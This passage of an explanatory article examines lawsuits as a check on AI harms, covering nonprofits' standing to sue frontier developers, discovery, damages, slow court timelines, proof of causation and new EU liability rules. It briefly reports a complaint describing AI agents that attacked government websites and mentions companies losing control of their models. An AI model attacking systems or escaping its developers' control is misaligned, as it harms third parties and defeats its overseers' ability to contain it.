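A private group can sue under this law only if it has already lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That claim may be enough to let them sue. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policy.

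Winning will be much harder. The complaint describes real incidents, including AI agents that attacked government websites, but past hacking is a better reason to order stronger containment than to stop all frontier development. A California appeals court has also refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, TikTok and other social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The facts differ, but the decision suggests California judges may be wary of using nuisance law for harms spread across society.

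An order against five American companies would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Companies that slow down together risk being sued for it. According to Bot Mutiny, a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

No judge had ruled on the nonprofits' case by 13 November, and no company had filed a response. If the judge lets even part of the case continue, the nonprofits can demand internal documents about how often the companies lose control of their models, whether or not the court orders a halt.

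### Documents, damages and proof

A court can force a company to give plaintiffs documents that it would not voluntarily show outside reviewers. In November 2025, filings in a case against social media companies revealed a Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the research without publishing it, and says the study's method was flawed. However, much of what companies disclose in lawsuits stays confidential, particularly if the case settles.

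Courts can also award damages, which compensate victims and make dangerous products less profitable. But bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unsettled claims may recover only part of what it owes them. The threat of damages may also do little to deter founders who have already sold their shares or moved to another company.

Lawsuits take a long time compared with the life of an AI model. Dozens of states sued Meta over harm to children in October 2023, and ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that they settled in August 2026, almost three years later. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but must do so before seeing most of the evidence. The main product changes at Character.AI and OpenAI came within about a year of the first suits, well before any trial, so publicity and the risk of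 losing seem to have brought about changes faster than the courts did.

Victims also have to prove that the product caused their harm. Suppose 100 users of a chatbot would have had a mental-health crisis this year anyway, and a design fault raises the number to 120. The fault has caused 20 crises, but the chance that it caused any particular one is one in six. US civil courts generally require a probability above one half, so if the victims had only these statistics, all 120 would lose, including the 20 harmed by the fault.

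Chat logs can solve this problem for some families because they record what the chatbot told a particular person. But they rarely settle whether the chatbot caused that person's distress, which may have had many other causes. Companies can also argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. OpenAI did so in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

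An error in a patient's record can be even harder to trace. The patient would have to show that the AI scribe made the mistake, that a doctor relied on it, and that the resulting treatment harmed them. A hospital that deletes its recordings after a few days may have destroyed the best evidence.

New EU rules on defective products will make such cases easier to prove. They treat software, including AI, as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence if the victim has a plausible case. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume that a defect caused the harm once the victim shows that this is likely, and the company can then try to prove otherwise. The rules apply only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so courts probably won't decide the first AI cases under them for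 several years.
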